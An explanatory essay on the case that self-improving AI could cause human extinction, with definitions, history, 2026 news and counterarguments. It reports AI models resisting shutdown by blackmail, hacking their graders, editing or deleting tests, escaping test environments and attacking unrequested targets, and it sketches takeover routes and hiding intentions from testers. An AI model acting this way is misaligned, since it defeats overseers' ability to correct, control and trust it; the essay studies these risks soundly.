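# Arguments that advanced AI will destroy humanity: fast capability growth, and whether the benefits justify the risk

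## What the dispute is about

Some AI researchers argue that an AI system able to do AI research could start a process that people cannot control. The system would help build a more capable successor, which would build an even better one, and within a few years or less the latest system would be smarter than any human. If its goals differed from ours and nobody could correct or stop it by then, it could kill everyone or rule the world permanently.

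The companies that build these systems mostly grant that the danger exists. They argue that AI could also cure most diseases and make the world far richer, and that careful developers can deliver those benefits without the disaster. Critics reply that even these benefits don't justify the risk, because humanity could still enjoy them if they came some years later but could not recover from extinction.

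People often make the argument about danger and the argument about benefits together, but some accept only one of them. Someone may think catastrophe is quite possible but that the benefits justify the risk, and a fair number of people at AI companies seem to hold this view. Someone else may think the chance of catastrophe is small and still oppose taking it, because the loss would be total. So even perfect knowledge of how fast AI will improve would not settle the whole dispute.

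### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it was not superintelligent because it could only play chess. A system that far outperformed the best people in fields as varied as chemistry, military command, programming and sales would qualify.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives an example in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an introduction written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. In her example, a company has an internal model that is better at improving AI than its top researchers are, so it would have a very strong incentive to hand the research over to the model. She writes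 that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so the company could run a great many copies day and night.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capability grow faster and faster. For example, capability might double in a year, then in six months, then in three. If each doubling instead takes as long as the last, because the easy discoveries have already been made, AI is still improving itself but there is no intelligence explosion.

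In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate such a period by compressing the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. President Kennedy gets 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum over Cuba. Inventions arrive ten times faster, but people think no faster than before, and their institutions keep roughly the same schedules.

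An AI system is aligned if it has the goals its makers intend, both in training and outside it. Situations outside training make this hard to achieve. Suppose a company wants working programs, so it rewards a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. The model may instead learn to pass the tests by any available means. The two goals produce the same behavior as long as cheating is impossible, but a model with the second goal may edit the test files once it has access to them.

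Control, by contrast, is people's ability to understand, correct and stop an AI system. Suppose a bank's AI agent begins sending customers' money to the wrong accounts. Whatever the agent's goals, the bank has control if it can notice the problem, work out the cause, halt the agent halfway through a transfer and retrain it. Alignment and control can each partly make up for a lack of the other. Engineers can fix a misaligned system that is under control, and an aligned system would seldom need stopping. The fear is that a system will be neither aligned nor under control, and too capable for anyone to get a second attempt at either.

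Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. A swarm of agents that hijacked thousands of computers for a weekend would not count, but it might well count if it copied itself onto machines all over the world, paid its electricity bills with stolen money and defeated every attempt to remove it.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any comparable permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed nine in ten people would fall outside this definition because the survivors could rebuild. The definition would probably include a world where machines permanently made every important decision, even if billions of people lived comfortably in it. Writers on the subject therefore often treat an AI takeover as a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

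### The idea since 1965

The idea long predates the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

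People who cite Good as the father of AI doom tend to leave out his paper's opening line: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He thought building one was urgent and desirable, and he dealt with control in a subordinate clause. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted the passage in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* and objected that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not remain anybody's tool. Good seems to have changed his mind later. According to his assistant, he wrote in an unpublished 1998 note that he suspected an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction. He had also expected one to be built before 2000, which did not happen.

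Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the first widely read book on the worry, *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, including a pointless one, and that its makers might be unable to correct a mistake once it was running.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three leading AI companies signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. The statement contains no estimate of the probability of extinction and no policy proposal, which is presumably why both people who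 wanted to ban the technology and people who were building it could sign.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and they mean the title literally. The mathematician Timothy Gowers put off reading it because he feared what it might oblige him to do. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reports that he finished the book within 24 hours and found it better than the reviews had led him to expect.

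### Why it became news in September 2026

For years most voters heard none of this. Kahn (2026) recalled in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that politicians who discussed AI regulation at all talked about data centers, utility bills, jobs and mental health. Then, on September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first big stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

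Two days later the post had 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Employees had quit AI companies over safety before, and Newton, a technology columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, says the post made little impression on him at first.

This time, people who still worked at the company publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above one in ten and said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising very capable models, as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

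*Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) notes that skeptics have long suspected AI companies of talking up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was marketing. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This rules out one motive, but it does not show that the warning is true. Coxon's post was testimony about what insiders believe, and readers could not check the unreleased models behind those beliefs. Axios urged readers to take the insiders seriously but said their warnings were impossible to validate.

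Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked what was different this time, since others had said much the same thing for years. In Kahn's summary, reports of "rogue AI" episodes and people's own experience of AI agents had made loss of control a respectable topic. Kahn adds that the timing probably helped, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

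That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organizations' computer systems. The OpenAI case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody got hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic harm, and he thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines.

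The heads of the companies responded within the week. Altman told *Fortune* that he favored a slowdown coordinated across the industry. Amodei published his essay, which gives recursive self-improvement as its first reason for slowing down. He wrote that since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He added that a slower pace did not mean a halt.

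The argument continued in the autumn. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement on November 18 about the risks Anthropic was taking, which soon had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The next day Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record.

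### Four positions

Much of the public debate treats people who disagree sharply as one group. "Doomer" can mean someone who expects everyone to die or someone who only wants AI companies to slow down. There are at least four positions worth distinguishing.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will almost certainly die. Critics sometimes miss that this claim is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book to persuade people not to build superintelligence.

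Senator Bernie Sanders holds that catastrophe is likely enough to justify a ban on building superintelligence, a claim that requires much less confidence. His stated reason is that the people making the technology admit it *could* threaten humanity's future. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, as Newton describes it, would outlaw developing superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development and direct the US government to seek international agreements to the same end. An October 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute presented a milder version of this view. More than 50,000 people signed its call for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported building it.

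Amodei thinks the risk is real and worth taking if developers are careful enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the odds depend on how people build AI, and so he rejects comparing it to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also runs a company worth more than a trillion dollars that depends on AI development continuing. That is a reason to examine his arguments closely, but it does not refute them.

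Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks AI does not pose a serious risk of human extinction. He argues that intelligence does not by itself create a drive for self-preservation or domination, and that a machine would have one only if people built it in.

People who agree on policy can disagree about the facts. Yudkowsky and Sanders both want a ban, but Yudkowsky argues that disaster is nearly certain, while Sanders argues that the danger is too great to accept. If alignment research cut the odds of disaster to one in twenty, Yudkowsky's argument would fail, but Sanders's might survive. Amodei and LeCun both want to keep building AI, yet Amodei asks for legal limits on self-improvement to contain a danger that LeCun does not believe in. People can also agree about the danger and respond differently. Coxon and Hubinger gave much the same account of it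 in the same week, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed.

Some well-informed people hold none of the four. Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, used to argue, much like LeCun, that an AI could want to kill us only if it had wants, and that it was not clear it would have any. He now thinks that most of his old objections were ones that occur to everyone first and have had standard replies for years, though he does not claim that the replies settle the matter. When a colleague founded an institute for mathematical work on AI safety, Gowers joined its advisory panel because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He reckoned that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by even 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

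## The argument that self-improving AI would destroy humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain, while other researchers who reason in much the same way put the odds at one in two or one in ten. The argument they share has six premises:

1. AI can far exceed human ability.
2. Once AI systems do AI research, they may get there quickly.
3. Training selects for behavior that scores well, which does not settle what goals a system ends up with.
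4. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it.
5. A sufficiently capable system would succeed.
6. Its success would kill people, as a means to its goal or as a side effect.

*The Problem* (Bensinger and Howe, 2025) makes the pessimistic case on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, makes a more cautious case.

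### Greater ability, reached quickly

The case for the first premise begins with the limits of the human brain, which has to fit inside a skull, runs on about 20 watts, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Bensinger and Howe point out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster. Larger brains were also hard to evolve, because a wider birth canal makes walking harder, whereas an engineer can often make an AI bigger by connecting more chips. Their favorite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and within three days played far better than any human, without training on any human games.

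Go may not be typical. *The Problem* claims that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In a discussion of the essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a critic gave chess, mathematics and programming as counterexamples, and a defender of the essay conceded that the passage was hyperbolic. But the premise requires only that machines eventually surpass people by a wide margin, as they did in chess.

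The argument would fail if extra intelligence stopped being useful a little above the human level. A genius, for example, has no advantage at calling a fair coin toss. If success in war, business and science depended mostly on luck, or on observations that nobody can speed up, even a mind a thousand times faster than ours would have little advantage.

The second premise depends on recursive self-improvement. When an AI system discovers a better training method, its developer can use that method for the next model. A better way to teach human researchers would take decades to produce people running laboratories.

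Self-improvement would still be slow if it depended on something AI cannot speed up, such as month-long experiments or building chip factories, or if each discovery made the next one much harder to find. Bensinger and Howe accept that things AI cannot speed up would cause delays. They write that a car 100 times faster does not let you buy groceries 100 times faster, because there is still traffic and you still have to walk around the store. They expect fast thinkers to find ways to run fewer and shorter tests, which seems likely, but it is hard to say how much time that would save.

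### Why training leaves goals open

Engineers build a modern AI system by writing a learning algorithm, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. Hinton has compared this to designing the principle of evolution rather than an animal. Engineers do not write the system's goals into it, and the score depends only on what the system does, so nothing in the procedure favors the goal the company intended over another that produces the same behavior.

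Evolution is the standard example. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but people did not end up caring about the number of their descendants above all else. They developed other desires, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until junk food was invented. Bensinger and Howe expect superintelligence to have similar goals, which went along with high scores in training but diverge from what the developers wanted once the system has new options. Carlsmith also finds the comparison with evolution "somewhat sobering", but he notes that people can steer AI training in many ways, while nobody was steering evolution.

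Researchers distinguish outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe to pursue, from inner alignment, which means getting the chosen goal into the system at all. A genie that grants a badly worded wish literally is an example of failed outer alignment. Bensinger and Howe think developers are nowhere near having that problem, because they cannot yet get a chosen goal into an AI. So their worry is not, as many people believe, about an AI that obeys its instructions too literally.

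Testing might not reveal that a system has the wrong goal. A system that understood its situation would have reason to behave well while people could still retrain it. Bensinger and Howe compare such testing to deciding whether to entrust someone with great power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching.

The premise would be false if good behavior in training reliably carried over to new situations, including those where the system could misbehave without consequences. If researchers could identify a system's goals from its internal workings and correct them, the premise would no longer matter. *The Problem* quotes researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who said in 2024 that the field was far from understanding these systems.

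Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that even a very intelligent system would not necessarily arrive at decent goals by itself. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The name refers to the axes of a graph, which are orthogonal (at right angles), so a point can be high on one and anywhere on the other. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Becoming smarter would make it better at counting but give it no reason to take up something more worthwhile.

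This sounds absurd partly because we judge the AI by human goals. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares imagines a being that cares only about titanium cubes. Humans would look monomaniacal to it, because we would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy people and never set one aside for cubes.

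Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely, and it allows for a company building an AI that is both brilliant and kind. The conclusion that the company probably won't also depends on the argument about training. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think anyone who fully understood what is right would be moved to do it. They have to explain why many intelligent people know they are behaving badly and continue anyway.

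### Why almost any goal would be dangerous

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot whose only goal was to play good chess would be dangerous unless its designers took special care. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things even without a survival instinct, because it could not win games while switched off and could find better moves with more computers.

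Bostrom generalized the point into what people now call instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. For example, a cancer researcher and a drug dealer could both use more money. Bostrom's list of these shared goals includes staying in existence, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology, gaining resources and keeping their current final goals.

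Bensinger and Howe use the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. If its makers retrain it to do something else, the ball may never reach the top, so the AI's current goal gives it a reason to prevent the retraining. A person in the way would be an obstacle to that goal, just as a wall would be. If this is right, a mistake in an AI's goal becomes harder to fix as the AI becomes more capable.

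Goals that look compatible can still conflict when resources are scarce. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which mostly lists gaps in this argument, gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if there is not enough energy to do all the painting and cutting, each has a reason to take the other's share.

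Gowers used to object to this part of the argument on the grounds that an AI might not have wants. This was his main point in a three-hour conversation he recorded with Yudkowsky in January 2025. The recording was never released, and Gowers suspects this was because he had offered Yudkowsky little except arguments "of zero interest to him". He came to see that he had been doing much the same thing as people who deny climate change, who annoy him when they repeat a claim that anyone could find the answer to in two seconds.

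People usually answer his objection with the example of a chess program. Stockfish, the strongest one, may not want anything in the way that people do, but it always plays to win, and if you block its plan it switches to another. Whether it has wants makes no difference to the person losing to it. Bensinger and Howe say that a system has goal-oriented behavior if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific outcome, and explicitly add that this does not require human-like desires or emotions.

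A better objection is that chatbots seem much less single-minded than Stockfish. Bensinger and Howe reply that this was why early chatbots were so bad at long projects. To finish a large engineering project, a system has to keep working toward the result when its first three plans fail, and companies are trying to build systems that do that.

Still, a system might work persistently yet stop when told to. Carlsmith's example is a perfect butler, who makes elaborate plans and understands the household very well but remains deferential. If developers could reliably build such systems, the premise would be false of them. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, doubts that anyone could make a system "deferential all the way down" in time, because that would take a mastery of AI's internal workings that nobody is close to having.

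### Why it would win, and why people would die

Bensinger and Howe compare superintelligence to, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than we do, which means they would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. They expect superintelligence to defeat us with better technology, as a modern army would defeat an 11th-century one, and to hide its intentions until it was sure to win.

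Soares described one way this could happen. An AI with an internet connection gets money anonymously and hires people it never meets to do laboratory work, such as making strands of RNA. Their work produces microscopic machines that spread silently until they are in everyone's bloodstream, then kill everyone at the same moment.

Carlsmith replied that such stories become harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking ability. That complaint seems fair, since nobody can test a claim about weapons that do not exist. Still, a beginner playing the chess program Stockfish cannot say how it will win but would be foolish to bet against it. However, Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent, whereas a superintelligence might start in a data center that people own, on electricity that they supply. The premise would be false if physical resources like these mattered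 more than cleverness, or if other AI systems of similar ability were defending us.

People often make the same point with chimpanzees. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, observes that one chimp could easily beat a person to death, but humans have nearly driven chimps extinct without meaning to. Carlsmith thinks the comparison is suggestive but "far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

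Bensinger and Howe give three reasons why a victorious AI would kill us, none of which requires it to hate us. We depend on air, water, sunlight and food, and the AI could use the matter and energy in these for almost any other purpose. We are also potential rivals, if only because we might build a second superintelligence with different goals. And even an AI that had nothing to fear from us might build so many self-replicating machines that their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

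Some economists are inclined to think that the AI might keep us around as trading partners. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything. Bensinger and Howe answer that the law fails when the stronger side gains more by taking than by trading. After the car was invented, people stopped trading with horses and turned the surplus ones into glue.

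The premise could be false if the AI cared about us even slightly, because a system that could use whole galaxies would give up very little by leaving us one planet. But survivors might still lose everything else, and Carlsmith's version of the argument ends with AI systems permanently disempowering humanity, whether or not anyone dies.

A few people accept the conclusion and don't much mind. The book's online supplement quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who imagines AI killing us all and asks "is it so bad?" Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI successor would probably not be worth the sacrifice, because it might not be conscious and, even if it were, would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. They say they would like humanity to build superintelligence someday, once people know much more about how to do it.

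### How much of this needs speed

An AI could acquire the wrong goal as easily over ten years as over ten days, and would have the same reasons to resist correction in either case. Carlsmith therefore puts less weight than many writers on recursive self-improvement and on one system pulling far ahead of the rest. Soares told Carlsmith that his own forecasts did not depend strongly on early AI speeding up the development of later AI, although a system that had escaped control might become more dangerous surprisingly quickly.

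Speed matters mainly because it leaves people less time to notice and fix mistakes. People disagree about how much more time would help. In the LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky argued that it would help little, and compared the problem to raising a dragon in a city. Its keepers learn everything they know from a baby dragon too weak to do serious harm. Once it can defeat the army and burn the city down, their methods have to work the first time. He wrote that it makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up.

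Yudkowsky then gave a hypothetical example in which 24 things change between AI systems that could not take over and systems that could. Careful engineers spot early signs of 12 of these changes and imagine another six in advance, which leaves six that nobody prepared for.

A critic answered that a new setting does not always break things. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anyone who predicts a failure has to say which differences matter and why. For AI, the critic thought the most frightening difference was that a system might be acting against its makers, who would see no problem until it was too late. Without that, the critic saw less reason to expect that methods which had kept working as AI improved would suddenly fail. Yudkowsky's opponents mostly accept that there is a first critical try, but they think earlier experiments can teach us something about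 how to pass it.

One participant estimated that a three-year period with AI systems at roughly human level, before any were obviously superintelligent, would make a takeover about three times less likely. During that time the systems could do safety research, and everyone could see what was coming. Yudkowsky doubted that people would use the time well, so by this point the disagreement was at least as much about human institutions as about AI. He wrote that Claude Sonnet was already deleting software tests it could not pass, and asked where the worldwide halt was.

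Speed could also do harm without any AI planning a takeover. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the worry that events might move too fast for people to make choices that matter, and that a future nobody is choosing would probably be bad. It also includes the reply that AI could speed up human decisions.

### How likely the disaster is

MIRI's leaders put the probability of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. They treat each step as the default outcome and ask what would prevent it, rather than estimating six probabilities and multiplying them. According to Bensinger and Howe, engineers get modern AI to work by failing repeatedly and trying again, which is not possible when a failure kills everyone. They also think that even a well-funded crash program would fail, because very few people can tell a good alignment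 plan from a fatal one and many others have strong incentives to lie about the plan they favor.

Bensinger and Howe also argue that most of the goals an AI might have would be fatal to us. Not knowing which goal it will get doesn't give us even odds of survival, they say, just as holding a lottery ticket doesn't give someone a 50% chance of winning. This is probably the weakest part of their case. Lottery draws are random, but companies train their models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so the resulting goals are not a random sample of all possible goals. The large number of fatal goals makes disaster likely only if training has very little influence on which goal the system gets. Bensinger and Howe believe something close to that, but the number of fatal goals is not evidence for it.

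Carlsmith divided his argument into six premises: (1) AI systems that can plan and that understand how power works become possible by 2070; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of them seek power and do enormous damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until humanity is permanently disempowered; and (6) that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 he estimated the probability that all six are true at about 5%, and called the estimate "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

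Soares took a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument and gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was a bit too low. Most of his hope came from the possibility that nobody would build the AI systems it describes by 2070. If they are built by then, his other two figures give 90%, about the same as MIRI's estimate.

Many people fall in between. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%. *The Problem* quotes Hinton saying that 10% over 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, but that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%. These numbers summarize how convincing each person finds the argument and are not measurements of the risk.

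### What happens when you multiply

The table below uses invented probabilities. Each is the chance that a premise is true if all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can far exceed human ability | 90% | 90% |
| AI research by AI gets there quickly | 70% | 63% |
| The system ends up with goals its makers did not intend | 60% | 38% |
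| Those goals lead it to seek resources and resist correction | 80% | 30% |
| It succeeds | 60% | 18% |
| Its success kills people | 90% | 16% |

Each premise is more likely than not, but the probability that all of them are true is only 16%. This result is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each premise. Six premises at 95% each give 74%, and six at 50% give less than 2%.

This calculation has at least two problems. One is that it treats a slow rise as safe. The table gives a 30% chance that AI does not get there quickly, and the multiplication leaves those cases out. If a slow rise cut the AI's chance of success from 60% to 20% and left the other numbers unchanged, the slow cases would add about two percentage points, bringing the total to nearly 19%.

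The other, bigger problem is that the premises tend to be true or false together, which people forget when they consider them one at a time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is powerful and hard to steer, in which case each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true. Otherwise, AI is weak or easy to steer, and each premise has a 10% chance. Someone who considers the premises separately will give each a 50% chance and multiply these to get 1.6% for all six. But all six have a 53% chance of being true together if AI is powerful and hard to steer. Since that case is 50% likely, the correct answer is about 27%, roughly 17 times higher.

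Using 50% for every premise is a mistake. If the first five premises are true, AI is almost certainly the dangerous kind, and the sixth should get about 90%. Soares says a related habit, the multi-stage fallacy, made his own 77% too low. People split an event into many stages, hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and end up with a small number that mostly reflects how many stages they chose.

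Dependence between the premises can also make the overall probability lower than the product of their individual probabilities. If AI systems with bad goals misbehaved early and in public, for example, governments might shut down the most dangerous projects. The same fact that made one premise more likely would then make the AI's eventual success less likely.

### Five kinds of extinction

People who hear these arguments often ask how AI would kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to answer that question. "Omnicide" means the killing of all or almost all humans. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is the Fields medalist whose safety institute Gowers now advises.

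They sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals or an AI. They put each scenario in the first class that fits, so every possible omnicide belongs to exactly one. The intent need not be to kill everybody, so a war that one government starts against another counts as intentional even if nobody meant it to spread.

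In their unintentional scenario, robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs, and soon make up most consumers and voters. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, so farmland disappears and people starve. In the state scenario, countries give their drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation, and one border incident sets off another until the war is global. In the company scenario, robotics firms fight their own governments until one firm vaccinates its staff and releases a pathogen. In the scenario about individuals, terrorists who want to end humanity practice in a simulated world until their plan works.

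The AI scenario begins with a social media system that infers people might switch it off. It sends a robot with cash to bribe an employee of another company, obtains a copy of a more general AI, and takes over the internet. A world war follows between the humans who side with the AI systems and those who don't. The survivors live pleasantly until the machines finish building an economy that does not need people and start harvesting living things, including humans, for fuel and building materials.

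This is the only one of the five scenarios that closely follows the six premises, though the social media system gets its desire to survive from training on human behavior, whereas Omohundro would have derived it from the system's goal. The unintentional scenario hardly uses the premises about goals. No robot in it hides its intentions or plans a coup, and humans lose control through markets and elections. Someone who rejected everything Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about goals would still have to worry about this scenario. Critch and Tsimerman do not estimate how likely any of their scenarios are, and sorting all conceivable disasters into five classes does not make any of them more likely.

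## The argument that this chain of reasoning fails

Most skeptics accept some of the six premises. Someone might agree that AI could far exceed human ability, and even that it could do so quickly, and still deny that it would try to take over, that it would succeed or that anyone would die. (Others doubt that self-improvement would keep accelerating, but that is a separate dispute.)

### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

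One objection is that instrumental convergence is weaker than it looks. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people use the term for claims of very different strength:

- **Goal Realization:** things such as money and survival would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
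- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's list of shared goals mostly support Goal Realization, but the argument for disaster depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He still hopes to be paid every month, and like most people, he pursues a moderate amount of power without wanting to rule the world.

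The obvious answer is that Thorstad holds back because he has human values, which a misaligned AI might lack. He replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the system barely minds disempowering humanity, or wants something else so much that it would disempower humanity to get it.

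Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined an AI that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he says was far from the best available, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. He thinks examples of AI learning the wrong goal come mostly from very simple systems. One program trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests, a mistake that any current language model can explain.

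This evidence is weaker than Thorstad thinks. GPT-4o's answer shows that it knew what people wanted, but pessimists expect a dangerous system to know that too, and to give the right answer when asked. What a model does can also differ from what it says. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reports a laboratory test in which Anthropic's model Claude was told that it would be shut down. Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button, and models from the other major developers often did the same. But blackmailing a fictional employee is very different from seeking permanent control of humanity, so Thorstad's distinction still holds.

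Another objection to the premise about goals is that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Breeders choose animals for their temperament. If careful people had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to be corrected, those humans might have stayed friendly even with abilities well beyond today's. This comparison is fairer, but unlike a dog, an AI model may be able to detect when it is being tested. According to Amodei, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests.

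### The theorem about shutdown

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their model has an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state *s* carries a reward *R(s)*, and a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. *V\*(s, γ)* is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*. They define the power of a state as:

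Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V\*(s, γ)* − *R(s)*]

E is the average over the sets of rewards the agent might have. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the agent's current position, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. Power therefore measures how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have.

Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. As an invented example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two places. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to these three outcomes. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so a patient agent would avoid shutdown in the other four. If the room had 99 places, the agent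 would avoid shutdown in 99% of cases.

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The proof is about avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. Power in their sense is useful for any goal, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

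He then supposes that engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will choose to go there. If that would work on a real AI, engineers have an easy fix. But if a real AI would see that counting sheep forever is much the same as being switched off, then we can't predict what it will do from the number of states, and the original argument fails.

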